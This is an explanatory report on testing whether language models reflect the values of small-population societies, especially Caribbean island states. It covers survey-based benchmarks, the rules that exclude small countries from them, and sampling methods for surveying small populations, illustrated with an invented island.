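# Measuring whether language models reflect the values of small-population societies

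## What it means for a language model to reflect a society's values

Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them for advice about children, work, money and family quarrels, and the answers favour some values over others. Since about 2023, researchers have tested whether such answers resemble the values of particular populations, mostly by comparing them with opinion surveys. This comparison is hardest for small-population societies. In Caribbean island states, for example, value surveys are rare, and many people speak a creole language at home but seldom write it.

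A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then train it further on examples and human ratings so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Both steps can influence its answers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, point out that the large American developers typically train on mostly English text and employ American crowd workers to rate the output. Because a model produces probabilities, it can answer the same question differently on different runs. A tester who asks a question a thousand times might get one option 60% of the time and another 40%. These shares are the model's response distribution, and a survey produces the same kind of distribution for people.

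In a value survey, interviewers ask a sample of a population what they think is important or right. The largest is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and, according to King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023), covers 120 countries over seven rounds. It first reached the Eastern Caribbean in 2006, when interviewers questioned 1,002 adults in Trinidad and Tobago in their homes. MORI Caribbean's *World Values Survey 2006* reports that respondents were shown a card with ten qualities that children can learn at home and chose up to five as especially important. Tolerance and respect for others came first with 82%, followed by obedience with 72% and religious faith with 69%. Independence got 55% and imagination 6%. The ten percentages add up to 488, or nearly five choices per person, so most respondents used all five and had to leave out other qualities to include obedience.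 The question therefore measures priorities, and someone who left out imagination may have had nothing against it.

Values differ from cultural knowledge, though many tests of "culture" cover both. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) separates what people believe from what they do and tests 12 models on each, using India as its case. The belief tests include 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion diverge. The practice tests include questions such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. That question has one right answer, while people in the same society answer a survey question about obedience differently. A model could name every dish and festival of a country correctly and still answer questions about child-rearing as an average American would. Etiquette falls in between. One question in the paper is whether a guest in India who starts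 eating with the left hand has behaved acceptably. Answering it requires knowing a custom, but the custom is itself a judgement about proper conduct.

### Few people, few speakers, little text

A small population limits how many respondents a survey can reach. A small number of speakers limits who can translate the questions and conduct the interviews. A shortage of text by or about a society limits what a model could have learned about it. A society can have any one of these problems without the others, though people often treat them as a single problem.

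The usual definition of a small state comes from development institutions. The World Bank's *Small States Update* (2025) defines it as a country with fewer than 1.5 million people, although the bank now also applies the term to all 50 members of its Small States Forum, ten of which are slightly above that threshold. The Commonwealth's *Small States Matters* uses the same threshold but makes exceptions for some countries, including Jamaica, where the latest census counted 2,774,538 people. Han (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Population Thresholds And Classification Stability*, found that economic volatility and openness to trade across developing economies between 2000 and 2024 decline smoothly as population grows, with no break at 1.5 million. The threshold is therefore a convention, but it is useful here because most Caribbean small states are far below it. The latest census counts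 in *Quick Insights*, from the Caribbean Community's statistics service, are 171,832 people in Saint Lucia, 109,021 in Grenada and 51,320 in St. Kitts and Nevis. Dominica had about 66,000 in 2024, according to the United Nations estimates in Worldometer's *Caribbean Population (LIVE)*. Six Eastern Caribbean states together have about 625,000 people, according to the World Bank.

A creole is a full native language that grew out of contact between other languages. Most of its vocabulary comes from one of them, which linguists call its lexifier. French is the lexifier of Haitian Creole and of the creoles of Saint Lucia and Dominica, and English is the lexifier of Jamaican Creole. A creole's grammar differs from its lexifier's, so Haitian Creole is a separate language rather than a dialect of French.

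Haitian Creole has more than 13 million speakers, many of them abroad, but its written record is thin. In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) searched Wikidata, the free database behind Wikipedia, for Haitian foods and found one usable entry. Iceland has fewer than half a million inhabitants and belongs to the Small States Forum, but its schools, courts, newspapers and publishers all work in Icelandic and have produced a great deal of text. The written record depends on which language people use when they write, and in Haiti that was long French.

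The written record of a society also includes text in other languages, some of it written by outsiders. Hotels and visitors may have written much of the English text about a holiday island, for example. A model trained on that text could describe the beaches in detail but have almost no information about how parents there raise their children.

An invented island can serve as an example. It has 110,000 people, about as many as Grenada, and 80,000 of them are adults. English is the official language, and most people speak a French-based creole at home, much as in Saint Lucia. Nobody has ever surveyed their values. A common shortcut is to let the language of a question stand for a society. Rystrøm and colleagues, for example, treated a question in Danish as coming from a Dane. This is reasonable for Danish but would not work for the island, because a question in English could come from anywhere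 in the world, and one in the island's creole could just as easily come from a neighbouring island with a similar creole.

### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose the island's education ministry is considering a chat assistant for parents, and the supplier says the underlying model "reflects the values of" the islanders. The phrase can mean at least four things, and each requires its own test.

| Claim | What a tester does | Human evidence it requires |
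|---|---|---|
| The model's default answers resemble the society's | Asks the survey question without naming a country or identity | The population's survey answers |
| The model predicts the society's answers | Asks what share of the population would choose each option | The population's survey answers |
| The model can answer as varied members of the society | Tells the model to answer as one described person after another, then pools the answers | Survey records of individuals, with age, sex, home language and so on |
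| The model's advice fits local norms | Collects replies to ordinary requests from users there | Local people's judgements of those replies |

Countries differ widely in their answers to the question about children's qualities. King's College London reports that in surveys held between 2017 and 2022, 58% of Nigerians chose obedience, compared with 21% of Americans, 12% of people in the United Kingdom and 3% of Japanese. In Trinidad and Tobago, the figure was 72% in 2006. That society can serve as the target in an example that tests a hypothetical model.

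The tester asks the imaginary model the question a thousand times without naming a country, and it includes obedience among its five choices in 200 runs. That 20% is close to the figure for the United States and far from the figure for Trinidad and Tobago. The tester then asks the same model what share of Trinidadian and Tobagonian adults chose obedience in 2006, and it answers "about 70%". The model fails on the first claim and passes on the second, which is consistent because the first figure describes its default answers and the second describes its information about the country. The pass may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the government of Trinidad and Tobago has published the survey report online. A model could have the number from there without being able to predict the answer to any question that nobody has yet asked.

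To test the third claim, the tester writes a thousand persona prompts, each telling the model to answer as a particular person, such as a woman of 40 from the south of Trinidad. If the model picks obedience for every persona, it matches the majority but leaves out the 28% who didn't choose it. Researchers call this flattening, the portrayal of a group as more uniform than it is. More subtly, the model might treat obedience and independence as opposites and give each persona only one. It could not then reproduce both survey figures, because 72% and 55% add up to 127%, so at least 27% of respondents must have chosen both. To check the exact overlap, the tester needs the individual records behind the published percentages.

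The fourth claim is the one the ministry cares about, and the survey is least useful for testing it. Suppose a father asks what to do about an eight-year-old who ignores instructions, and the model suggests explaining the reasons and agreeing on a rule together. Knowing that 72% of a society prize obedience isn't enough to judge whether this advice suits it, because parents who want obedience disagree about how to get it, and quite a few might welcome the suggestion. Somebody has to show the reply to local parents and ask them. Agarwal and colleagues did something close to this. They had 115 Indian participants write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and write an email asking a boss for leave, while a model suggested text. The suggestions shifted the writing towards Western or exotic versions of Indian life. This is evidence about writing help, and only indirectly about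 advice. GPT-4o, the only frontier model in their benchmark tests, is also well behind the models of late 2026.

All four claims need a date. In Britain, 50% of respondents chose obedience in 1998 and 11% did in 2022, so a Caribbean figure from 2006 may be badly out of date, and a model that departs from it could be closer to present opinion than the survey is. The card in the later surveys also included an eleventh quality, good manners, which could take one of a respondent's five choices, so the gap between 72% and 21% is only approximate.

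### Distributional, steerable and Overton pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism, or ways a single model could serve people who disagree. Much of the research literature uses these terms to classify claims that a model reflects a society's values.

A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

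$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* an answer, *g* the group of people who serve as the reference, *M* the model and *H* the humans. For the children's question, the model would have to choose obedience in about 72 runs out of 100.

Steerable pluralism means that a model, when told to adopt a particular perspective, gives answers that faithfully follow from it. The perspective may be a culture, a religion, a school of thought or a single value. A model that gives a different answer for every nationality is responding to the label, but its answers may be stereotypes.

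Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question together. If asked whether children should learn obedience, it would give the case for obedience, the case for independence and perhaps the view that a child needs both, without having to say how many people hold each view.

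The first of the four claims is a case of distributional pluralism. The second fits the scheme badly, since a model can report that 72% chose obedience without ever choosing it itself. The third needs steering for each persona and a distributional match for the pool. Advice can fall under steerable pluralism if the user has made their beliefs clear, or under Overton pluralism if not. Writers in the field also use the terms inconsistently, so two papers on "cultural alignment" can measure different things. Rystrøm and colleagues define it as reproducing a population's distribution of views, while *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a use of steering.

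Wu and Bodhwani add that a claim must state whose answers count, and they show that a perfect national match can hide large errors for particular groups. Suppose three quarters of the invented island's adults speak creole at home and one quarter speak English, and that 80% of the creole speakers but only 40% of the English speakers would choose obedience. The national figure is then 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. A model that predicts 70% for everybody matches the national figure, but its prediction is 10 points too low for creole speakers and 30 points too high for English speakers. In Wu and Bodhwani's own example, a model swaps the opinions of two equally sized groups and still scores perfectly on the total.

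In their review, 29 of 70 works available by mid-October 2026 stated both a form of pluralism and a measured group of people to compare models with. Several of those 29 tested distributional or steerable pluralism country by country, but none tested Overton pluralism for a country. A ministry that wanted to know whether a model lays out the range of views among the country's citizens would therefore find no ready example among them.

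### Whether a model should mirror a majority

A close match is not always desirable. In the 2006 survey, 66% of respondents in Trinidad and Tobago named homosexuals among the groups they would not like to have as neighbours, though the question did not ask about legal rights. A model that reproduced this distribution would give that answer in about two runs out of three. Sorensen and colleagues list this among the limitations of distributional pluralism, because the model will produce an opinion more often the more common it is, even if the opinion is harmful.

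There is still a serious case for mirroring. Sorensen and colleagues note from earlier studies that many models lean towards the views of wealthy, liberal, white American men, and a model that cannot be moved from one outlook is of little use to people who do not share it. A developer that declines to mirror the islanders replaces their views with its own, though they did not elect it. Mirroring selectively does little to help, because a developer that follows the majority on obedience but not on neighbours is still deciding which of the islanders' opinions deserve respect.

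Opponents can reply that the people whom the 66% would rather not have as neighbours also belong to the society. A young man on the island who asks how to tell his parents he is gay is a local user, and what most of his neighbours think is a poor guide to helping him. On this view, rights exist to protect people against majorities, and how common an opinion is does not count in its favour. Majority opinion is also not illiberal on every question. In the same survey, 66% disagreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

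Sorensen and colleagues suggest that having the model match the population only within a window of reasonable answers might reduce the problem. But by their definition, an answer can count as reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it, so the views of both the 66% and the remaining 34% would qualify. Excluding either view would require an extra rule imposed from above, and people would then disagree about who should write it. Sorensen and colleagues concede a similar difficulty for steering, where someone has to decide which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

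Keeping the four claims apart removes part of the disagreement. Someone who objects to a model repeating the majority's view in its advice may well want the same model to report that view correctly to a researcher or journalist. Measurement cannot settle the remaining disagreement over advice. A tester can establish that a model's answers differ from the survey by 5 points on obedience and 50 points on neighbours, but whether the 50-point gap is a defect or a safeguard depends on one's views on rights and on who may set the rules for a foreign product. A ministry that does not want the model to mirror the survey on certain questions can at least name those questions before it sees the scores.

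## Finding existing survey data and checking who is missing from the benchmarks

The quickest way to learn what a population thinks is to use an existing survey, and most published tests of language models do so. Researchers turn the survey's questions into prompts and compare the model's answers with the respondents'. This produces a benchmark, a fixed test that others can run on other models. A society that interviewers never visited cannot be in the benchmark, and some that they did visit drop out while the researchers prepare the data.

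### How a survey becomes a benchmark

The first step is to choose the survey questions. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, started with 257 multiple-choice questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2017 to 2022) and kept the 161 asked in all 59 countries they studied. They then dropped the only remaining question about corruption, because a topic with a single question would give an unstable score. The other 160 cover 11 topics, including religion, migration, trust and politics. Giuliani, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *CAVA*, used only 25 questions from the same wave to demonstrate a tool that shows models' answers on a world map.

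The next step turns individual answers into shares. For each group of people and each question, Jian and colleagues compute the share who chose option *o*, which amounts to

$$s_o = \frac{n_o}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the group who gave a valid answer and $n_o$ is the number of them who chose *o*. If 40 people gave valid answers and 30 of them said that family is very important, the share for that option is 0.75.

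The percentage of respondents who agree with a statement depends on whether the undecided are counted. If 60 of 100 respondents agree, 20 disagree and 20 don't know, agreement is 60% with the undecided included and 75% without them. Weighting can also change the result. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2010, Wave 6* (2021), a record in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, notes that the sample in Trinidad and Tobago had too many people aged 65 and over, and that the final data carry weights to correct for age and other characteristics. If older people were 30% of a sample but 15% of adults, and 90% of them but only 65% of younger people chose obedience as a quality for children, the unweighted figure would be 72.5% and the weighted one about 69%.

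The wording of the prompts determines what a benchmark can test about a model. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested default answers by putting survey questions to ten models 20 times each without mentioning a country or identity. Jian and colleagues used persona prompts that gave a country and two traits, such as age and income, and recorded the probability of each answer option. Giuliani and colleagues told the model to be an average citizen whose beliefs match the most frequent ones in the country. A model that follows this prompt will give the most common answer, so its answers will not show how divided the country is.

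The last step is to score how close the model's answers are to the survey's. Giuliani and colleagues' map colours each country by this score and leaves a country white if it has no survey data. In their sample prompt, they ask for the views of a citizen of Aruba, a Caribbean island that the seventh wave did not cover. The model will still answer, but there is no survey data to check its answer against.

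Researchers developed the method on the United States. OpinionsQA (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared models only with US demographic groups, as Wightman and colleagues point out. GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to many countries and, according to Giuliani and colleagues, draws on the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. WorldValuesBench (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also uses the World Values Survey and tests how well models predict a person's answers from their demographic traits. Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five OpenAI models on a cultural map, which positions countries by their survey answers on two scales and therefore leaves out countries without a survey. The models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

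Many benchmarks use the World Values Survey, so they share its gaps and may also share a problem with memorisation. Wightman and colleagues think it highly likely that current models have memorised the survey's questions and results, and they chose a European survey partly for that reason. Giuliani and colleagues saw a sign of this when the model Mixtral, answering one question for France, referred to the content of two other questions from the survey.

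### Which small societies have survey data

GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists every country in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with interview dates and languages. The wave's 66 countries and territories include three small states, Andorra, Cyprus and the Maldives, and the Chinese territory of Macau. The European Values Study, a partner survey, adds Estonia, Iceland and Montenegro. No independent Caribbean state took part in either survey. The region's only entry is Puerto Rico, a Spanish-speaking US territory, for which IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) records 1,127 cases.

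Caribbean data are much easier to find in the AmericasBarometer, which LAPOP Lab, a research group at Vanderbilt University, has run since 2004. According to LAPOP's *About the AmericasBarometer*, it has covered 35 countries in 11 rounds, and anyone can download the data for free. LAPOP (2023) reports samples of about 1,500 or more in each of eight Caribbean countries for that year's round, counting Belize and Suriname. LAPOP's *AmericasBarometer, 2016/2017 Technical Information* describes its first survey in Saint Lucia, which interviewed 1,019 adults in 2016. LAPOP also surveyed five other small Eastern Caribbean states for the first time that year.

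| Society | Survey | Year | People interviewed | Language or other detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | World Values Survey | 2018 | 1,004 | Catalan, English, Spanish and French |
| Cyprus | World Values Survey | 2019 | 1,000 | Greek and Turkish |
| Maldives | World Values Survey | 2021 | 1,039 | Dhivehi |
| Puerto Rico | World Values Survey | 2018 | 1,127 | Spanish |
| Trinidad and Tobago | World Values Survey | 2010–11 | 999 | Extra interviews with people aged 65 and over |
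| Haiti | World Values Survey | 2015–16 | 1,996 | Catalogue entry has the wrong sampling plan |
| Haiti | AmericasBarometer | 2023 | 1,611 | A Creole questionnaire exists from 2008 |
| Bahamas, Belize, Dominican Republic, Grenada, Jamaica, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | AmericasBarometer | 2023 | 1,521 to 1,660 each | Grenada's first survey was in 2016 |
| Saint Lucia | AmericasBarometer | 2016 | 1,019 | English |
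| Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, St Kitts and Nevis, St Vincent and the Grenadines | AmericasBarometer | 2016 | 1,002 to 1,017 each | First survey in each country |

A small state can be included in such a series once and then dropped. LAPOP's *Studies by Year* shows that the AmericasBarometer grew from 11 countries in 2004 to 29 in the 2016/17 round, then shrank to 20 in the next. LAPOP interviewed 1,004 Grenadians in 2016 and returned to the island in 2023, but that round included none of the other five Eastern Caribbean states. According to Americas Quarterly (2026), the 2026 round has 25,282 interviews in 21 countries, five fewer countries than in 2023. The World Values Survey may soon have more data, since its eighth wave began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026 (World Values Survey).

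The AmericasBarometer mainly covers democracy, governance, migration and security. It can help test whether a model can accurately report how much Jamaicans trust their courts, but it is a weaker basis for claims about religion or family life. A ministry that wants to test a chat assistant for parents would need to check the questionnaire first.

Other survey series are less useful for the Caribbean. The European Social Survey, which Wightman and colleagues used, interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel for its 2023–24 round. The Gallup World Poll covers more countries. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used a set of its climate questions that covered 125 countries, with a median of 1,000 respondents in each. For creole speakers elsewhere, Afrobarometer is the place to start, because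 it has surveyed Mauritius, Seychelles and Cabo Verde, three countries where most people speak a creole.

A survey can include a country without giving its creole speakers a fair chance to take part. *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v6.0.0*, by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, requires a translation into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak. On the invented island, where three quarters of adults speak creole at home, this rule would require a creole questionnaire. LAPOP used a creole questionnaire in Haiti, and Vanderbilt University's *Democratic values in Haiti, 2006-2008* (2019) prints it in full, so a tester can reuse its wording. In Saint Lucia, however, LAPOP's interviewers worked in English.

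On the invented island, that choice could lower the survey result by 6 points. There, 80% of creole speakers and 40% of English speakers would choose obedience, which makes 70% overall. Suppose that interviews are in English and half of the creole speakers decline because they are not comfortable in it. Creole speakers then fall from 75% to 60% of the sample, and the survey result is 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 40 = 64%. A model that correctly predicted 70% would appear to be 6 points too high. The creole speakers who did agree might also answer differently in English, and weighting by home language would not correct that.

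### How rules for inclusion remove small societies

Researchers usually exclude small societies unintentionally, by setting a minimum number of respondents. They do this because shares from a handful of people are unreliable. If the true share is 50%, a random sample of 11 people has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and one of 30 people has about 9. Small societies can fall below the minimum when researchers divide a national sample into many groups and apply the minimum to each.

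Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, defined groups by a combination of seven traits: country, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity, and whether a person lives in a town or the countryside. They required at least 30 responses from each group to each question. Only 17 of the countries and territories in the seventh wave had any groups that met this requirement, and none of them is a small state.

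A sample of 1,000 is unlikely to include enough people from every demographic group. With three categories each for age, education and class, and two each for sex, religiosity and place of residence, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 possible groups per country, and the average group has fewer than five respondents. Even if people were spread evenly across the groups, getting 30 in each would take 6,480 respondents, which is one adult in twelve on the invented island.

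Sample size doesn't fully explain which countries are included. The United States had 2,596 respondents and is missing from the 17, while Libya had 1,196 and is among them. This may be because a sample in which most people share the same religiosity and education puts many respondents in each of a few groups, whereas a varied sample spreads them thinly over many. Alternatively, the American data may lack one of the traits. If the first explanation is right, the rule favours societies whose respondents look similar on the recorded traits, which is unhelpful in a test of whether models portray people as too uniform.

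Jian and colleagues were more lenient, defining groups by country and only two other traits and keeping those with more than 10 respondents. Andorra, Cyprus and the Maldives all remained in the data. Andorra has even fewer inhabitants than the invented island, so a tiny population alone doesn't rule a country out if somebody pays for a thousand interviews. According to Haerpfer and colleagues, the World Values Survey's target for countries with fewer than 2 million people is an effective sample of 1,000, meaning a sample as precise as 1,000 people drawn at random. The target for most larger countries is 1,200.

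The choice between the two minimums could decide whether the island's language groups are visible. A survey of 1,000 islanders would include about 250 who speak English at home. Dividing them by sex and five age groups would give ten groups averaging 25 people. Most of these groups would meet the requirement of more than 10 people, but most would fall short of 30.

Puerto Rico is missing from Jian and colleagues' data, even though it had more respondents than Andorra, Cyprus or the Maldives. They removed sub-national regions such as Northern Ireland, and probably removed Puerto Rico because it is an American territory. This left the Caribbean with no entries. The same rule would exclude Martinique and Guadeloupe, where people speak French-based creoles, because both are legally part of France.

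Another rule, to use only questions asked in every country, makes comparisons fair, but it removed all the questions about science and technology from Jian and colleagues' benchmark. It also makes it harder to add countries. In its sixth wave, the World Values Survey let a country omit up to 12 questions. If a new country had omitted 12 of the 160 in the benchmark, the researchers would have had to drop those questions for every country or leave the new one out.

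A benchmark restricted to shared questions also discards questions that matter locally, such as those on language use and ethnicity that the World Values Survey added for its 2006 survey in Trinidad and Tobago. A tester would need these to find out whether a model's errors fall mainly on one language group.

The exclusions can also make a model look better than it is. Jian and colleagues found that models simulate people in wealthier countries more accurately, so if the missing countries are poorer, an average over the rest may overstate the model's accuracy. Researchers could instead keep small groups and publish their wide margins of error, or at least list the societies that each rule removed.

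### Stopgaps and their errors

If the target society has no recent survey, a tester can use an old one, but its figures may be out of date. The World Values Survey last covered Trinidad and Tobago in the winter of 2010–11 and Haiti in 2015–16. British support for obedience fell by about 1.6 points a year between 1998 and 2022. At that rate, a 2010 figure would be off by about 26 points by 2026. Nobody knows whether Trinidadian opinion has changed as quickly or in the same direction, so a tester cannot simply correct the old figure.

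Old surveys may also be poorly documented. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2015-2016, Wave 6* (2021), the catalogue record for Haiti, describes a sample spread across Spain's 17 autonomous communities in proportion to population. This text was evidently copied from another record. The 1,996 Haitian interviews may still be useful, but a tester who wants to know how the respondents were chosen will have to ask the investigators.

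A regional average may describe none of the societies it draws on. In LAPOP's 2016 surveys of six Eastern Caribbean states, the share of people who had been a victim of crime in the previous five years was 11.1%, 11.5%, 12.4%, 20.7%, 21.2% and 23.7%. The mean is 16.8%, and no state is within 3 points of it. Being a victim of crime is an experience rather than a value, so opinions on child-rearing might be more alike across the islands, but a tester would have to show this before using an average. Weighting the average by population creates a different problem, because Jamaica would count 16 times as much as Saint Lucia.

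People from the island who live abroad are often easier to reach, particularly through online panels in cities such as Toronto or London, but they are a different population. They may have been younger or better educated than their neighbours when they left, and years in another country can change what they think about raising children. The World Values Survey sensibly counts only people who have lived in the country for the past six months. Emigrants' answers are the right comparison if the chat assistant is for families abroad, but if it is for families on the island, a tester could at most use them to try out the questions.

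The remaining option is to use data from a larger neighbour, which for the invented island would be Saint Lucia. A neighbour's figures are a useful baseline that a model ought to beat, but using them in place of the island's own can reverse the result of a test. Suppose 72% of the neighbours would choose obedience, and 50% of the islanders would. A tester who uses the neighbour's figure would mark a model that predicts 52% for the island as 20 points out, when it is only 2 points out, and would give a perfect score to a model that predicts 72% for every society in the Caribbean.

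## Sampling a small population and estimating its views from few respondents

If no usable survey of the target society exists, researchers have to run one and decide how many people to interview. An island with 80,000 adults needs almost as many interviews as a country with 200 million.

### Margins of error

In a simple random sample, every adult has the same chance of selection. Two such samples contain different people, so the share who choose obedience as a quality for children varies from one to the next. The standard error measures this variation:

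$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the true share and $n$ is the number of interviews. About 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, a distance pollsters call the margin of error. This margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so this section calculates margins using $p = 0.5$. For 1,000 interviews, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the margin of error is ±3.1 points.

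The size of the population does not appear in this formula. It enters through the finite population correction, a factor by which statisticians multiply the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of adults in the population. The factor is below 1 because the people in the sample are no longer a source of uncertainty. For 1,000 interviews on the invented island it is 0.994, which reduces the margin from 3.10 to 3.08 points. The UN Statistics Division notes in a chapter on design effects that the correction is negligible in most national household surveys.

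Population size affects the margin of error once the sample is a sizeable share of the population. Suppose 1,500 of the island's creole speakers are migrants from Haiti, who speak Haitian Creole rather than the local creole. A simple random sample of 500 of these migrants has a margin of error of ±3.6 percentage points, compared with ±4.4 for 500 people from a very large population. The table shows how many interviews would match the precision of 1,000 interviews in a large country.

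| Adults in the population | Interviews needed for ±3.1 points | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005% |
| 80,000 | 988 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 910 | 9% |
| 1,500 | 601 | 40% |

If an interview costs the same everywhere, equally precise figures cost about 2,500 times as much per adult on the island as in the large country. This may be one reason small states drop out of survey series.

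Real surveys are usually less precise than these figures suggest, because interviewers save on travel by choosing a number of villages and questioning several people in each. Neighbours often attend the same church and send their children to the same school, so the tenth interview in a village adds less information than the first. The statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the sample's structure raises the variance of an estimate. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975) derives it from the variance of a sum. If $m$ people in a village give answers that each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two of them is $\rho$, the variance of their sum is $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Independent answers would give $m\sigma^2$. Dividing one by the other leaves

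$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

With 10 interviews per village and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9. The margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.9}$, from ±3.1 to about ±4.3 points, and the 1,000 interviews give only as much precision as 526 independent ones. Reaching the World Values Survey's target for small countries, an effective sample of 1,000, would take 1,900 interviews.

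Spreading the interviews over more places reduces the margin of error. Interviewing five people in each of 200 places gives a margin of ±3.7 points, compared with ±5.3 for 20 people in each of 50 places. Distances on a small island are short, so the extra travel may be affordable. The value of $\rho$ differs between questions, and analysts can only calculate it once they have the answers. It is likely to be high for questions about religion if most villages have a single church.

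Margins of error are much wider for subgroups. If the sample includes 120 English-speaking men under 40 scattered across the island, the margin for that group is about ±9 points. If they all come from a dozen villages, with ten men in each, the design effect applies in full and the margin is about ±12 points. A model's estimate could then differ from the group's survey figure by 10 points and still be right.

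Nor does any of these margins allow for people who refuse to take part. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives an approximation for the resulting bias:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(\psi, y)}{\bar{\psi}}$$

where $\psi$ is a person's probability of responding, $\bar{\psi}$ its average and $y$ the person's answer, here 1 for choosing obedience and 0 for not choosing it. The previous section described a survey in English that half of the island's creole speakers declined. The average response probability in that example is 0.625 and the covariance is −0.0375, so the bias is −0.06, the same 6 points by which the survey fell short of the true 70%. The number of interviews does not appear in the formula. Ten thousand interviews in English would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error around it.

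### Reaching people when no list exists

A simple random sample requires a list of everyone in the population, and nobody keeps a list of the island's Haitian migrants. Interviewers could instead knock on randomly chosen doors, ask which language people speak at home, and continue only if the answer is Haitian Creole. The migrants are just under 2% of adults, so finding 500 of them would take about 26,700 of these short conversations, one for every three adults on the island. Some migrants without papers would probably give a stranger a false answer.

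Interviewers can screen fewer people if the migrants live close together. If 1,000 of them live in a district with 4,000 adults, screening 1,600 people there should find 400 migrants. The other 500 migrants live among the island's remaining 76,000 adults, where screening 7,600 people should find 50. Interviewers would therefore screen 9,200 people to get 450 interviews, compared with 24,000 if they screened the whole island at a uniform rate. Leaving out the migrants who live outside the district would reduce screening further, but those migrants may have been on the island longer or married into local families, and their views may differ as a result.

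Such a design oversamples the district, so the analysis has to correct the imbalance with weights. Each respondent in the district represents 2.5 migrants, and each respondent elsewhere represents 10.

Oversampling is also useful when a group is easy to find but too small a part of an ordinary sample. A proportional sample of 1,000 islanders includes about 250 English speakers, which gives a margin of ±6.2 points for that group. If the survey instead takes 500 people from each language group, the margin is ±4.4 points for both. In the running example, 80% of creole speakers and 40% of English speakers choose obedience, so the raw average of this sample is 60%. Weighting each creole speaker as 120 people and each English speaker as 40 gives the correct 70%. The national figure is slightly less precise than with a proportional sample, with a margin of ±3.5 points instead of ±3.1.

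When screening is impractical, researchers can use respondent-driven sampling, in which respondents recruit one another. Public health researchers use it to study groups at high risk of HIV. Haitian migrants, for example, might trust a cousin who recruits them more than an interviewer at the door. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (Gile, Johnston and Salganik, 2012) describes the procedure. Researchers pick five to ten members of the group as "seeds" and give each a few coupons, usually three, to pass on to other members. People who bring in a coupon take part and get coupons of their own to pass on. Researchers usually pay respondents for the interview and for each person they recruit. In 12 studies in the Dominican Republic in 2008, they paid about $9 for the interview and $3 per recruit.

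Someone who knows many other members is more likely to be offered a coupon, so popular people are too numerous in the sample. The usual estimator corrects for this by giving each respondent a weight of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of members the respondent reports knowing:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{j \in I} 1/d_j}{\sum_{j \in S} 1/d_j}$$

$S$ is the whole sample and $I$ the respondents with the trait in question, such as choosing obedience. Suppose 50 people in a sample of 100 each know 20 others, and 40 of these 50 choose obedience. The other 50 each know 5 others, and 20 of them choose it. The raw share is 60%. The weighted share is (40/20 + 20/5) / (50/20 + 50/5) = 6/12.5, or 48%.

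This correction works only under strong assumptions. Chains of acquaintance must connect the whole group, and acquaintance must be mutual. Respondents must count their contacts accurately and choose at random whom to give a coupon. Recruitment must also run for enough waves that the choice of seeds no longer affects the sample, which takes longer if people mostly know others like themselves. Such clustering is a particular problem for a survey of values. If the migrants belong to two churches whose members rarely mix, and every seed comes from one church, the coupons may never reach the other, whose members may disagree with the first about obedience and faith. According to *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*, an evaluation of online recruitment in Belgium, it is unclear how often studies meet these conditions, because many do not report the information needed to tell.

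The estimator also assumes that the same person could take part twice, which makes little difference in a large population but can matter in a small one. The Dominican studies covered 3,866 sex workers, drug users and men who have sex with men in four cities. Three of the 12 studies missed their target sample size because respondents could find nobody else to recruit. In six of the 12, at least a quarter of those who returned for a second interview had tried to give a coupon to someone who had already taken part. About 10% of all respondents said they knew more participants than the total number of group members they had reported knowing. Gile and colleagues attribute this mainly to inaccurate reporting, which is worrying because the weights depend on the reported totals.

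*Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (2010) introduced an estimator that allows for a small population. When Gile and colleagues applied it to the Dominican data, most figures moved by less than one percentage point, so allowing for the small population seems to have made little difference. However, the estimator requires the size of the population, which may be only a guess for unregistered migrants.

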